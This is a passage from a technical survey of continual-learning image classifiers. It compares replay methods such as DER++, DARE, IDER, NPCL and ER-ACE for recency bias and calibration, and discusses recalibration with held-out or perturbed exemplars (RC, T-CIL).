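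Controlling only the average of the later classes' scores raised accuracy to 24.8%, and penalising only the differences between them raised it to 29.0%. Doing both raised it to 37.1%. Presumably, if only the average is fixed, one later class can still score high if the others score low.

For classes the model already knew, DER++ benefits from the saved information about which classes resemble each other. For an image of a tiger, the researchers kept the tiger score but shuffled the scores of the other known classes within each task, so that a motorcycle might get the score of a wolf. This lowered performance by 4.7 points, although the set of values and each task's total probability stayed the same. Replacing those scores with their average within each task lowered it by 3.4 points.

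Deng and colleagues measure task bias with an offset, a single number added to all the logits of the latest task. They chose it so that the model's average probability for that task equaled the task's share of the images, 10%. In a separate set of models, this offset reduced the drop caused by removing the matching from 14.9 points to 1.8. As described earlier, it hardly changed the drop caused by rearranging the known classes' scores.

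The same offset changes the comparison between standard replay methods, here averaged over 32 seeds:

| Method | Accuracy as trained | Accuracy after the offset |
|---|---|---|
| ER | 21.8% | 36.0% |
| DER | 35.2% | 40.9% |
| DER++ | 37.0% | 41.7% |

Adding one number after training recovered 14 points for ER, so recency bias in the output layer caused a large part of its errors. DER++'s lead over ER shrank from 15.2 to 5.7 points. Most of that lead therefore came from reducing the bias, and the rest from distinguishing the classes better.

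Matching the later classes' scores made the model 18 points more accurate on older tasks but 9 points less accurate on the latest one. When the researchers told the models which task each image belonged to, the models without this matching were 5 points more accurate than those with it.

Deng and colleagues didn't measure ECE, but they found that removing the matching for later classes raised negative log-likelihood by 1.6 in DER++ and by 17.6 in DER. DER's loss does not use the stored labels, so nothing else limits the new classes' logits on old images. An increase of 17.6 is far more than lower accuracy alone could cause, and it means that the new classes' logits exceeded the correct ones by very large margins. This is strong evidence that matching the later classes' scores as well as the old ones' prevents extreme overconfidence.

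Replacing scores with a constant works only if the model saved them before it learned the classes. X-DER, an extension of DER, updates those scores after the model learns the new classes, and replacing the updated scores with their average lowered performance by 6.4 points. The experiments also cover only two image datasets and three versions of one type of network, all with outputs for every class from the start.

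The results after the offset vary with the network. With the smaller ResNet-32, the model without matching for later classes was 1.6 points more accurate than full DER++ once both had an offset. To apply the offset, the developer also needs to know how common the latest task's classes are. If their share rises from 10% to 50% and the developer keeps the old offset, accuracy drops by 6 to 8 points.

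### Comparing ER across papers

Published ECE values for ER on Split CIFAR-100 range from 28% to 46%, even though all four of these papers divide the dataset into ten tasks of ten classes:

| Source | ECE | Accuracy | Network | Stored images | Optimiser and epochs per task | Values averaged over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | 27.6% | 56.5% | ResNet-32 | 2,000 | as Hwang and colleagues | ten training stages |
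| Hwang and colleagues | 27.7% | 56.5% | ResNet-32 | 2,000 | Adam, 200 | tasks (probably training stages) |
| Li and colleagues | 38.4% | 40.4% | ResNet-110 | 4,000 | AdamW, 50 | end of training only |
| Liu and colleagues | 45.6% | 40.5% | ResNet-18 | 2,000 | SGD, 50 | end of training only |

The biggest difference is when the researchers measured ECE. Yun and colleagues average it over all ten stages of training, which usually gives a lower value than measuring at the end. Hwang and colleagues describe their value as an average across tasks, but they almost certainly averaged over the stages too, because Yun and colleagues repeated Hwang's protocol and got nearly identical results. The other two papers report ECE measured only after the last task.

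The sums of accuracy and ECE are much closer together, at 84%, 84%, 79% and 86%, so all four models were probably about equally confident on average. The lower ECE values in the first two rows therefore mostly reflect the higher accuracy of the early stages and don't show that those models were better calibrated at the end.

Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues report nearly the same accuracy, but their ECE values differ by 7 points, so here the difference must come from confidence. The networks, optimisers and buffers differ, and no experiment has changed them one at a time. Chance may also play a part, since results vary widely between Li and colleagues' three seeds. Liu and colleagues don't state how many bins they used, which could also shift their value a little.

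The type of network can matter more than any of these details. Yun and colleagues also ran ER on CIFAR-100 with a vision transformer and the same number of stored images. The model reached 91.0% accuracy with an ECE of only 6.2%, again averaged over the stages. Accuracy that high almost certainly required pretraining on a much larger dataset. Replay alone therefore doesn't determine how overconfident a model becomes, and the ECE of a small network trained from scratch is a poor guide to that of a large pretrained one.

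The abbreviation DER can also be misleading because it refers to two methods. Hwang and colleagues and Yun and colleagues use it for Dynamically Expandable Representation, which adds a feature extractor for each task. Hwang and colleagues report an ECE of 22.4% for this method on CIFAR-100, about twice the 10.8% that Liu and colleagues report for Dark Experience Replay with the same number of stored images. The papers also measured these values at different points in training.

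## Replay methods built to reduce drift and recency bias

Ordinary replay leaves two problems largely unsolved. The features of old images drift when a new task begins, and the output layer still trains on more images per class from the current task than from earlier ones. Some newer methods address the drift by changing how the whole network trains, and others correct only the output layer. Most of the calibration results come from the first group.

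### DARE: moving new images instead of old ones

Jeeveswaran and colleagues found that, on DN4IL with 50 stored images, the features of stored images shift abruptly when training switches to a new domain, and accuracy on the first domain drops at the same time. DARE is designed to fit the new domain's images into the region of feature space that the old images occupy.

The model has one encoder, which computes the features, and two output layers. One output layer trains with cross-entropy. The other trains with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls the outputs for images of the same class together and pushes those for different classes apart. From the second domain on, the training epochs cycle through three stages:

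1. **Divergence.** The encoder stays fixed while the two output layers learn to disagree on images from the new domain.
2. **Adaptation.** The output layers stay fixed while the encoder learns to make them agree on those images. It can do this only by moving the new features to where the output layers already agree, which should be the region of the old images.
3. **Refinement.** The whole model trains on the new images with their labels.

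All three stages also train on the buffer, using both its labels and its saved logits, so that the output layers stay correct on old images while learning to disagree on new ones.

DARE's first two stages don't use the new images' labels, so it trains on those labels in only 17 of the 50 epochs per domain, while ER and DER++ use them in all 50. Training on labels enlarges the logits, so DARE's smaller logits on the last domain may partly come from this shorter training. Running DER++ with a third of the epochs would test this, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

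The accuracy results also suggest that DARE learns new domains slightly less well than DER++. With 200 stored images, the reported final accuracy and forgetting imply that DARE averaged about 53% accuracy on each domain just after training on it, compared with 56% for DER++. DARE's final accuracy was still higher because it later lost 15 points on the earlier domains, while DER++ lost 24.

### Saving logits from the middle of training

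DARE also changes when the program saves images and their logits. Ordinary reservoir sampling can save them at any point in a task. DARE adds a preliminary draw, which an image passes with this probability:

chance = exp(−(e − E/2)² / (2σ²)) / (σ√(2π))

Here e is the current epoch, E is the number of epochs per task, and σ sets the width of the bell curve. If E is 50 and σ is 5, an image has an 8% chance of passing in epoch 25, a 1% chance in epoch 15 or 35, and almost none in epoch 5 or 45. Images that pass then go through ordinary reservoir sampling.

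This avoids the mistakes in early logits and the near-certainty of final ones, which show little about which classes resemble each other. It should also keep confidence lower. Jeeveswaran and colleagues tested the effect on accuracy but not on calibration. These are their results on DN4IL (the caption says 50 stored images, but the values match the paper's results for 200):

| Method | Ordinary reservoir sampling | Mid-training sampling |
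|---|---|---|
| DER++ | 35.7% | 37.6% |
| DARE | 36.2% | 40.6% |

With ordinary sampling, DARE was barely more accurate than DER++, so the three stages added little by themselves at this buffer size. DARE's advantage also depends on the benchmark. On iCIFAR-20 with 200 stored images, DARE reached 58.5% and DER++ 58.4%. The size of DARE's calibration improvement is unknown because the only evidence is the plot described earlier, which has no values.

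### IDER: passing each image through the model twice

An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing, as with rounding a number. Liu and colleagues apply this idea to a classifier that takes two inputs, an image and a guess at its label. The guess enters about halfway through the network and is usually "empty", meaning it gives every class the same probability. During training, the guess is the true label 10% of the time.

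Each training image passes through the model twice. On the second pass, the guess given to the model is its own output from the first. The cross-entropy loss applies to both outputs, so the model learns to leave a correct answer unchanged. Liu and colleagues found that the output changed much more when the guess was wrong, so the size of the change is a useful sign of error.

IDER then compares the model with a frozen copy saved at the end of the previous task:

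loss = ‖f_t(x, empty) − f_(t−1)(x, f_t(x, empty))‖²

f_t is the current model and f_(t−1) is the frozen copy. Suppose the animal classifier is learning cows and horses and now labels a stored photograph of a cat as a cow. The program passes the photograph and this answer to the frozen copy, which learned cats in the previous task and will probably still favour cat. The difference between the two outputs becomes a loss that moves the current model back towards cat. If the current model also made the second pass, training could reduce the loss by making the second answer as wrong as the first.

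Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from the comparison with the frozen copy. On CIFAR-100 with 500 stored images, ER reached 24.4% accuracy with an ordinary network and 24.7% with the two-input network and two-pass training. Adding the comparison raised accuracy to 44.8%. The comparison is a form of distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. The experiment doesn't include simpler distillation from the same copy, so it is unclear how much feeding the answer back contributes.

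With the same buffer, IDER lowered ER's ECE from 64.6% to 13.7%. Accuracy rose by 21 points, which accounts for less than half of the 51-point drop in ECE. Average confidence must also have fallen, from probably around 88% to at most 58%. A larger buffer, by contrast, leaves ER about as confident as before.

With 2,000 stored images, IDER had an ECE of 12.9%, compared with 10.8% for plain Dark Experience Replay, whose accuracy was 6.5 points lower. IDER's calibration advantage over methods that match logits therefore depends on the buffer size.

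Liu and colleagues probably also copied some of their baselines from Jha and colleagues, since the ECE values for ER and Dark Experience Replay with the smaller CIFAR buffers match to the last digit. That can hardly explain a drop of 51 points, but it makes small differences between methods less trustworthy. Liu and colleagues also report one ECE per model instead of one per task, so they don't measure how IDER affects calibration on earlier tasks.

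IDER adds a second forward pass and about 6% more weights. During training it also needs the frozen copy, which takes about 48 megabytes at standard precision, while the 2,000 stored CIFAR images take about 6. Comparisons at equal buffer size don't count the frozen copy's memory.

### NPCL: a module for each task

A neural process predicts from a set of labelled examples, called the context, and produces a distribution of possible outputs instead of a single one. In NPCL, Jha and colleagues use the replay buffer as the context. The model has a shared module and one module for each task. To reduce drift in these modules as later tasks arrive, extra loss terms keep the distributions learned for old tasks close to their earlier form.

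On CIFAR-100 with 500 stored images, NPCL had an ECE of 20.0%, against 24.8% for Dark Experience Replay, with almost the same accuracy (37.4% and 36.6%). On CIFAR-10 with 200 images, its ECE was 21.0%, against 29.9%. An ordinary neural process trained with replay also had a lower ECE than ER on CIFAR-100 (54.4% against 64.6%), although it was only about one point more accurate. So predicting a distribution seems to reduce confidence somewhat even without separate modules.

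NPCL makes the model larger and slower. On CIFAR-100, it has 24.1 million weights instead of 11.2 million. Processing the CIFAR-10 test set took 19.6 seconds with 200 context images and 84.9 seconds with 2,000, compared with 3.7 seconds for ER. NPCL also needs the stored images after deployment, but privacy rules may prevent a developer from keeping them that long.

Jha and colleagues note that NPCL saves storage because it doesn't keep logits. With 500 stored images from Tiny-ImageNet, it keeps about 6,000 numbers besides the images, compared with 100,000 for Dark Experience Replay. This saving is far smaller than the 13 million extra weights NPCL adds. NPCL's random sampling also makes it incompatible with logit matching.

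### SAMix: training on blended images

SAMix, by Dang and colleagues, builds on methods that give each class a fixed direction in feature space, with equal angles between every pair. Training pulls the features of each image towards its class's direction. SAMix adds blends of two images, such as 60% cat and 40% cow, and pulls their features towards a point on the arc between the two classes' directions. These intermediate targets should make the change from one class to the next more gradual and so reduce overconfidence.

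The point has to lie on the arc because the features always have length one. The midpoint of a straight line between two perpendicular features would have a length of only 0.71. On CIFAR-100 with 200 stored images, using the arc instead of the line lowered average per-task ECE from 11.4% to 9.8% and raised accuracy from 43.8% to 47.0%.

With 500 stored images, SAMix's blending raised the accuracy of one of the two methods on CIFAR-100 from 41.7% to 55.9% and lowered average ECE from 9.8% to 7.8%. Accuracy on the latest of the five tasks rose from 51% to 80%, which implies an increase from about 39% to 50% on the earlier ones. The gap between new and old tasks therefore grew from about 12 points to 30.

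Blending increased training time by 14% to 28%. The developer must also know the total number of classes in advance to set the directions, which is a serious restriction in a system that keeps receiving new classes.

### Weight aligning

Weight aligning (WA) corrects the output layer after each task. It assumes that new classes have longer weight vectors and therefore larger logits, and shrinks them by the ratio of the average lengths:

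γ = average norm of old classes' weights / average norm of new classes' weights

Suppose the animal classifier's weight vectors have lengths of 1.8 for cat, 2.2 for dog, 2.4 for cow and 2.6 for horse. The averages are 2.0 for the old classes and 2.5 for the new ones, so γ is 0.8. Ignoring biases, multiplying the new weights by 0.8 does the same to their logits. This is the effect on one photograph of a cat:

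| Class | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3.0 | 33% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Dog | 1.0 | 5% | 1.0 | 6% |
| Cow | 3.5 | 55% | 2.8 | 39% |
| Horse | 1.5 | 7% | 1.2 | 8% |

The prediction changes from cow to cat, which a single temperature cannot do. The horse's probability rises slightly even though its logit falls, because the cow's logit falls by more. The correction would move a negative logit for a new class up towards zero, so it works as intended only if the new classes' logits are mostly positive.

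WA also depends on the new classes' weight vectors being longer than the old ones', which they aren't always. Lin and colleagues trained ER on CIFAR-100 in two stages of 50 classes, with 5,000 stored images and a single pass over the data. The average norm was 2.08 for old classes and 1.86 for new ones, but accuracy was 17.7% on the old classes and 36.9% on the new. WA would have multiplied the new weights by 1.12, strengthening the bias toward new classes. That bias came from the angles between features and weight vectors and the bias terms, which averaged 0.22 for new classes and −0.22 for old ones. A developer can catch this problem by comparing the norms before applying WA.

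### Cosine classifiers and DLER

LUCIR removes weight lengths from the prediction. Its logits are the cosine of the angle between the features and each class's weight vector, multiplied by a scale that is usually 10. The logits can't exceed that scale, but this only loosely limits confidence. If 100 classes have weight vectors at equal angles to each other and an image's features point exactly along one of them, the model's confidence in that class is still 99.6%.

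A cosine classifier can also keep the recency bias in the angles. Lin and colleagues compared cosine logits with ordinary dot-product logits in the two-stage experiment, choosing separately what to use for current images, for stored images and at test time:

| Current images | Stored images | Test | Old classes | New classes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dot product | dot product | dot product | 17.7% | 36.9% | 27.3% |
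| cosine | cosine | cosine | 14.9% | 38.9% | 26.9% |
| cosine | cosine | dot product | 28.8% | 27.6% | 28.2% |
| cosine | dot product | cosine | 0.5% | 42.2% | 21.3% |
| cosine | dot product | dot product | 30.9% | 28.1% | 29.5% |

The first row is ER and the second is the cosine classifier, which was slightly more biased than ER. Testing the same cosine-trained model with dot products removed the bias.

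The last row is the basis of DLER. Its current images train the model through cosine logits, whose gradient is always perpendicular to the weight vector, so they can turn an old class's weight vector but cannot shorten it. Stored images train the model through dot-product logits, which can lengthen the old classes' vectors. In this experiment, the average norm ended at 2.52 for old classes and 1.51 for new ones. The model depends heavily on these lengths. When they were left out at test time (fourth row), it recognised almost nothing from the first stage. Applying WA to such a model would equalise the norms and undo much of the correction.

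The full version of DLER adds a weighted mix of both losses on stored images, a contrastive loss, and a preference for storing images for which the dot product gives the correct class a higher probability than the cosine does. To choose these images, it scores the entire buffer after every update. With 1,000 stored images, this requires forward passes on about 1,000 images after each training step on 20 images.

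### Separating the losses on new and old images

ER-ACE keeps the loss on new images from pushing down the logits of classes absent from the current batch. It computes the softmax over only the classes in that batch for new images, but over all classes seen so far for stored images. If the current batch contains cows and horses, the loss on a cow image pushes down the horse logit but not the cat or dog logits. The loss on a stored cat image still pushes down the logits of all the other classes seen so far.

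ER-ACE also changes the offset from class frequency. On a current image, the gradients on the new classes' biases sum to zero, so current images cannot raise those biases as a group. The balance between new and old classes therefore depends only on the buffer. With reservoir sampling, each class has about the same share of the buffer by the end of a task, so an ideal model's offset should be close to zero. In the earlier example, which used the same sampling, ordinary replay gave new classes an offset of 1.79 in the fifth task. Early in a task, when the buffer holds few new images, ER-ACE should favour the old classes.

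Chrysakis and Moens train the output layer separately. This lets the encoder learn from the current images without biasing the output layer toward them, even though they outnumber the replayed ones.

Lin and colleagues compared all these corrections on CIFAR-100, with ten tasks and a single pass over the data. The values are final accuracy, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | 100 stored images | 1,000 stored images |
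|---|---|---|
| ER | 9.0% | 17.6% |
| Cosine classifier (LUCIR) | 11.1% | 17.4% |
| WA | 10.9% | 21.7% |
| Chrysakis and Moens | 9.5% | 22.1% |
| ER-ACE | 12.1% | 23.1% |
| DLER | 14.4% | 25.1% |

WA helped here even though the norms were reversed in the two-stage experiment, so the norms probably develop differently over ten tasks. An earlier version of DLER, without the contrastive loss or the new storage rule, reached 24.6% with 1,000 images, so combining the two kinds of logits accounts for most of the gain.

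The methods also differ in how much accuracy they lose on new classes. In a variant with an extra layer and 1,000 stored images, ER correctly classified 50.5% of images from the latest task and 11.7% of those from earlier tasks. ER-ACE scored 17.3% and 19.1%, the correction of Chrysakis and Moens scored 17.5% and 18.4%, and the core of DLER scored 34.7% and 18.0%. All three raised accuracy on earlier tasks by similar amounts, but the core of DLER was about twice as accurate as the other two on the latest task.

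Lin and colleagues report no calibration results for any of these methods, and equal accuracy on old and new tasks doesn't imply equal calibration. DLER lengthens the weight vectors of old classes, which could make the model more confident when it wrongly predicts one of them.

### Do accuracy and calibration improve together?

Liu and colleagues report a "strong correlation between improved calibration and higher accuracy." The table shows accuracy and then expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-100, both in percent. DER is Dark Experience Replay. BFP adds a loss that keeps the previous model's features recoverable from the current ones with a linear transformation.

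| Method | 500 stored images | 2,000 stored images |
|---|---|---|
| ER | 23.4 / 64.6 | 40.5 / 45.6 |
| DER | 34.8 / 24.8 | 50.1 / 10.8 |
| ER with IDER | 44.8 / 13.7 | 56.6 / 12.9 |
| BFP | 46.7 / 11.9 | 57.4 / 9.3 |
| BFP with IDER | 48.5 / 8.9 | 57.7 / 8.3 |

With 500 images, the methods rank in the same order by accuracy and by calibration. Adding IDER to ER or to BFP improved both measures in all 12 comparisons, which covered three datasets with two buffer sizes each. These 12 results are good evidence for this particular change to the training loss.

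It is weaker evidence for a general rule. DER breaks the pattern with 2,000 images. On Tiny-ImageNet with 4,000 images, DER was the least accurate of the five methods, at 20.4%, but its ECE of 10.5% was slightly lower than that of ER with IDER, which was more than twice as accurate. BFP alone had a lower ECE than ER with IDER in all six settings, although their accuracy never differed by more than 2.4 points. The largest difference was on Tiny-ImageNet with 500 images, where ECE was 9.5% for BFP and 21.6% for ER with IDER. BFP's listed settings suggest that it ran on top of DER++, so matching saved logits may partly explain its lower ECE.

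Hwang and colleagues provide a broader comparison of ECE before recalibration. On CIFAR-100, ECE was 27.7% for ER, 22.0% for EEIL and 8.9% for WA. EEIL distils from the previous model and then fine-tunes on equal numbers of old and new images. It was only about 3 points more accurate than ER, so roughly half of its improvement in ECE probably came from lower confidence. WA's low ECE makes sense because it reduces the logits of the classes that the model predicts too often. But the full method also uses distillation, so alignment may not explain the whole difference.

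Dynamically Expandable Representation is the clearest counterexample. On Tiny-ImageNet, it was the most accurate method in the comparison but also the worst calibrated, with an ECE of 39.0%. Hwang and colleagues found that it memorised stored images on CIFAR-100, and this memorisation may explain its high confidence on unseen images.

SAMix is another exception, since on CIFAR-10 it raised the accuracy of one method but worsened its calibration, as described earlier.

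These results are compatible because higher accuracy reduces overconfidence only if confidence rises by less than accuracy does. IDER raised accuracy and lowered confidence, so both measures improved. An evaluator therefore can't use accuracy to predict which of two methods is better calibrated.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on the setting. The output-layer corrections are meant for class-incremental learning. When every task has the same classes, WA has no new weights to shrink, and ER-ACE has no absent classes to protect except those missing from a batch by chance. DARE is the only one of these methods with calibration results on a domain-incremental benchmark. NPCL was about as accurate as Dark Experience Replay on rotated and scrambled digits, but Jha and colleagues measured its ECE only in class-incremental learning.

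| Method | Main requirement | Calibration results in the papers above |
|---|---|---|
| DARE | saved logits and known task boundaries | a plot without values |
| IDER | a frozen copy of the previous model | ECE |
| NPCL | a module per task, and stored images at test time | ECE |
| SAMix | the total number of classes in advance | average per-task ECE |
| WA | known task boundaries | ECE |
| LUCIR | a cosine output layer | none, only accuracy |
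| ER-ACE | separate losses for new and stored images | none, only accuracy |
| Chrysakis and Moens | separate training of the output layer | none, only accuracy |
| DLER | scoring the whole buffer after each update | none, only accuracy and bias |

For class-incremental learning, WA is a sensible first choice if the new classes have larger weight norms, because the alignment itself takes almost no computation and can be undone. If the data arrive as a stream without clear boundaries, ER-ACE is the simplest option. The developer would have to measure its calibration and check whether accuracy on the newest classes has fallen too far.

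Methods that need more computation help more when the buffer is small. On CIFAR-100 with 500 stored images, IDER was 10 points more accurate than Dark Experience Replay, and its ECE was 11 points lower. With 2,000 images, IDER's accuracy gain was smaller and its ECE was slightly worse, so a developer who mainly wants reliable probabilities may do just as well with Dark Experience Replay's saved logits.

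Saved logits take up little space. For a Tiny-ImageNet image, 200 logits at 32-bit precision add 800 bytes to about 12,300 bytes of pixels. But the developer has to save them during the original training. If the buffer contains only images and labels, the developer can still use IDER if the previous model is available.

DLER scores the buffer repeatedly during training, which could be too slow for a model that must keep up with a live stream but matters less for one that learns a new task once a month. NPCL adds computation to every prediction, which is hard to justify unless the application needs its uncertainty estimates. If overconfidence is the only problem, a temperature correction after training takes less computation than any of these methods, but it can't fix the model's mistakes when it assigns old images to the wrong task.

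## Recalibrating a trained model with limited old data

A developer can also keep the training method and correct the model's confidence afterwards, usually by fitting a temperature. This takes little computation but requires labelled images the model has not trained on. In continual learning, these are scarcest for the earlier tasks, which need the largest correction.

### Fitting a temperature

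The developer runs a validation set through the finished model, saves the logits, and searches for the temperature that minimizes cross-entropy loss. The model's weights stay fixed. At the best temperature, the loss has zero slope in 1/T, so the average logit of the correct class equals the average of all logits weighted by the model's probabilities. The loss has only one minimum, so a simple search finds it.

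The same number divides every logit, so the largest logit stays the largest and accuracy cannot change. Li and colleagues also tested two more flexible methods, which add a layer after the logits *z*:

p = softmax(Wz + b)

Matrix scaling fits a full matrix W and an offset b for each class. Vector scaling requires W to be diagonal, so each class gets only its own multiplier and offset. With 100 classes, temperature scaling fits 1 parameter, vector scaling 200 and matrix scaling 10,100.

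Vector and matrix scaling treat classes differently and can therefore change the model's answers. For instance, negative offsets for the new classes would reduce recency bias. But matrix scaling is hard to fit. On a jointly trained CIFAR-100 model, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 14.6% to 7.8% and vector scaling lowered it to 5.8%, while matrix scaling raised it to 28.0%. The ECE after matrix scaling ranged from about 10% to 60%, depending on the learning rate.

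### Which images to fit it on

The earlier two-class example shows how much the choice of images matters. The middle row adds images from the replay buffer:

| Images | Confidence | Accuracy | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest task, held out | 95% | 92% | 1.2 |
| Old tasks, from the replay buffer | 99.3% | 99.9% | 0.7 |
| Old tasks, held out | 85% | 60% | 4.3 |

The developer usually has images from the latest task and the buffer, but needs old images that the model hasn't seen. The temperature fitted on the latest task would lower confidence on unseen old images only from 85% to 81%. The temperature fitted on the buffer would raise it to 92%, making the overconfidence worse.

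Hwang and colleagues decided against calibrating on the buffer because the model has memorised its exemplars. If the model classified every stored image correctly, the loss would keep falling as the temperature approached zero, so there would be no best temperature.

Studies disagree about how much the latest task's data helps. These are ECE values for ER before and after temperature scaling on new-task images only:

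| Source | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 27.7% | 16.3% |
| Yun and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 27.6% | 16.1% |
| Yun and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet | 45.7% | 27.3% |
| Yun and colleagues | ImageNet, 5,000 stored images | 30.0% | 29.7% |
| Yun and colleagues | CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| Serra and Buettner | CIFAR-100 | 35.6% | 35.4% |
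| Serra and Buettner | Tiny-ImageNet | 38.1% | 39.5% |

The groups disagree partly because they measured at different times. The first two average over all training stages, including the first, when the new task is the only task. Hwang and colleagues found that the new-task temperature moved further from the best overall temperature with each task. Serra and Buettner measured only at the end, when the mismatch should be largest. But timing can't explain the ImageNet result, which is also an average over stages.

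A better explanation may be that new-task data can correct only the overconfidence that all tasks share. After the first task, Yun and colleagues' models were overconfident by 18 points on Tiny-ImageNet and 7 points on CIFAR-100, and were not overconfident on CIFAR-10. New-task scaling later lowered ECE in the same order, by 18 points on Tiny-ImageNet, 11 on CIFAR-100 and 4 on CIFAR-10.

Serra and Buettner's CIFAR-100 model fits this too. New-task scaling changed its ECE on the latest task by only 0.1 points on average, so the model probably had little shared overconfidence to remove. Early stopping may be the reason, because it limits how far logits grow. Hwang and colleagues, by contrast, always trained for 200 epochs per task. No experiment has varied training length alone, so this explanation remains a guess.

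Held-out old images avoid the mismatch, but reserving them leaves fewer for training. When Hwang and colleagues reserved a quarter of the CIFAR-100 buffer for validation, ER's accuracy fell from 56.3% to 53.6%, a loss about as large as the gain from replacing ER with EEIL. Holding out 500 images of each new task lowered accuracy only from 56.5% to 56.3%, because each task has 5,000 images.

The developer can instead store extra images that never enter training. Serra and Buettner keep about as many of these as the replay buffer holds, which doubles the storage. They could have kept fewer, since halving the number on CIFAR-100 left their method's ECE at about 7.5%. *Continual Calibration* (2026) uses the same kind of separate store for language models.

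Comparisons at equal replay-buffer size don't count the extra images stored for recalibration. A fair baseline would also train on those images, which would raise its accuracy and probably lower its ECE without any recalibration.

### Replayed Calibration

Replayed Calibration (RC), the method of Li and colleagues, stores some of each task's validation images. After every task, it fits the temperature or the added layer on these old images together with the current validation set. The table shows accuracy and then ECE on Split CIFAR-100, both in percent:

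| Calibration | ER | DER++ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 / 38.4 | 35.2 / 36.5 |
| Temperature, latest task only | 23.2 / 23.7 | 32.8 / 28.4 |
| Temperature with RC | 15.3 / 14.6 | 41.8 / 27.5 |
| Vector, latest task only | 35.0 / 50.1 | 23.3 / 34.6 |
| Vector with RC | 46.8 / 26.0 | 34.3 / 9.6 |
| Matrix, latest task only | 34.7 / 49.8 | 19.0 / 37.3 |
| Matrix with RC | 46.4 / 27.1 | 37.3 / 8.5 |

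Matrix scaling with RC cut DER++'s ECE from 36.5% to 8.5%. Accuracy rose by only 2 points, so most of the improvement came from lower confidence, which fell from about 72% to at most 46%. Adding RC lowered ECE in 34 of 36 comparisons across all benchmarks, training methods and types of scaling, which is strong evidence that old validation images improve calibration.

Temperature scaling should not change a model's answers, but accuracy changed here because Li and colleagues kept the fitted temperature or layer in the model while it trained on later tasks. Each calibration therefore affected later training, so the results in the table come from different models, not from one model with different corrections.

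Keeping the temperature during training can also undo the correction. If *T* is 2, the loss is computed from halved logits, so training can restore the old probabilities by doubling the logits. This may be why temperature scaling with RC left DER++'s ECE at 27.5%. With 100 classes, a high enough temperature can lower confidence to about 1%, so a single temperature should have been able to remove more of the gap. The fit also ran for only 100 iterations, which may not have been enough.

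The authors compared keeping the layer with discarding it before each new task, using matrix scaling and RC on CIFAR-100, and decided to keep it. Discarding it led to complete forgetting of the first task, while keeping it gave higher accuracy and lower ECE. The complete forgetting is puzzling because, if calibration had changed only the added layer, discarding it would have left an ordinary DER++ model, which doesn't forget completely. Something else in the procedure may have differed between the two runs.

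Matrix scaling with RC also works partly as replay, because fitting W and b minimises the same loss as training an output layer, on labelled images from every task. It raised the accuracy of naive fine-tuning on Split MNIST from 19.9% to 37.8%. The paper distinguishes RC from replay on the grounds that the stored validation images are used for calibration and not accuracy.

A developer who wants only to recalibrate should add the temperature to a copy of the model, use that copy for predictions, and continue training from the original. Accuracy then stays the same, and the developer can refit the temperature after each task.

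### T-CIL: making exemplars hard again

Hwang and colleagues designed T-CIL for developers who have no held-out old images. It alters the stored exemplars so that the model gets some of them wrong, then fits a temperature on the altered images. The alteration is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels that makes the model favour a chosen wrong class:

x′ = x − ε · sign(gradient of the loss for the chosen class)

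Here ε is the strength of the change, which is the same for every pixel. After each task, T-CIL takes these steps:

1. Fit a target temperature on held-out images from the new task.
2. Compute the average features of each class from its exemplars.
3. Push each new-task exemplar towards the class whose average is farthest from its features. Search for the ε at which the best temperature on these altered exemplars equals the target.
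4. With the same ε, push each old exemplar towards the nearest wrong class and each new one towards the farthest.
5. Fit the final temperature on all the altered exemplars, using their true labels.

Suppose the animal classifier has just learned cows and horses. An old cat exemplar might move towards dog, which takes little change, while a new cow exemplar moves towards the animal it least resembles. Perturbations of the same strength therefore cause more mistakes on old exemplars than on new ones, which imitates the lower accuracy on old tasks. The final temperature is higher than the new-task temperature.

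On CIFAR-100, this lowered ER's ECE to 5.7%, compared with 16.3% for new-task scaling and 27.7% without recalibration. The different directions for old and new exemplars are essential:

| Direction of the push | ECE |
|---|---|
| Random class for all exemplars | 15.1% |
| Nearest class for all | 16.4% |
| Farthest class for all | 14.5% |
| Nearest for old, farthest for new | 5.7% |

The first three rows are close to the result of new-task scaling, as expected. If old and new exemplars move in similar directions, the strength that reproduces the new-task temperature on the new exemplars produces a similar temperature on the old ones.

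The method does not guarantee that the old exemplars become as hard to classify as unseen old images. Between the fifth and tenth tasks, the gap in T-CIL's error rates grew by about 145%, from 17.8 to 43.7 points, while the real accuracy gap between new and old tasks grew by only about 60%. The paper inaccurately calls these increases proportional, but both gaps widened, which is apparently enough for the method to work on this benchmark.

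T-CIL worked less well on CIFAR-10, where ECE fell only from 28.2% to 17.7%. With WA on Tiny-ImageNet, ECE rose from 11.0% to 11.4%. WA has already reduced the new classes' logits, so the usual difference between old and new tasks may no longer exist.

An independent comparison by Liu and colleagues supports the main result. With 2,000 stored CIFAR-100 images, ECE at the end of training was 45.6% for ER, 19.3% for RC and 8.7% for T-CIL. T-CIL had a lower ECE than RC in five of six settings. The exception was CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images, where T-CIL had very few exemplars to alter and its ECE was 22.5%, compared with 16.4% for RC.

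With 500 CIFAR-100 images, T-CIL's ECE of 15.8% was close to IDER's 13.7%. However, IDER also nearly doubled ER's accuracy, and adjusting the temperature cannot improve accuracy.

### How one temperature harms the latest task

RC with temperature scaling and T-CIL both apply one temperature to every image. In the two-class example, suppose there are nine old tasks and one latest task, all the same size. The temperature with the lowest loss over all ten is about 3.1. It lowers confidence on the old tasks from 85% to 64%, close to their accuracy of 60%. On the latest task it lowers confidence from 95% to 72%, although accuracy there is 92%, so the model goes from 3 points overconfident to 20 points underconfident.

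Serra and Buettner measured this effect in trained models. The table gives the average ECE over tasks at the end of training, then the change in ECE on the latest task, in percentage points. DATS is their own method.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 30.8% | 35.6% | 38.1% |
| RC | 12.2% (+7.7) | 10.0% (+6.4) | 14.5% (+7.2) |
| T-CIL | 12.3% (+7.3) | 9.6% (+7.1) | 10.5% (+16.8) |
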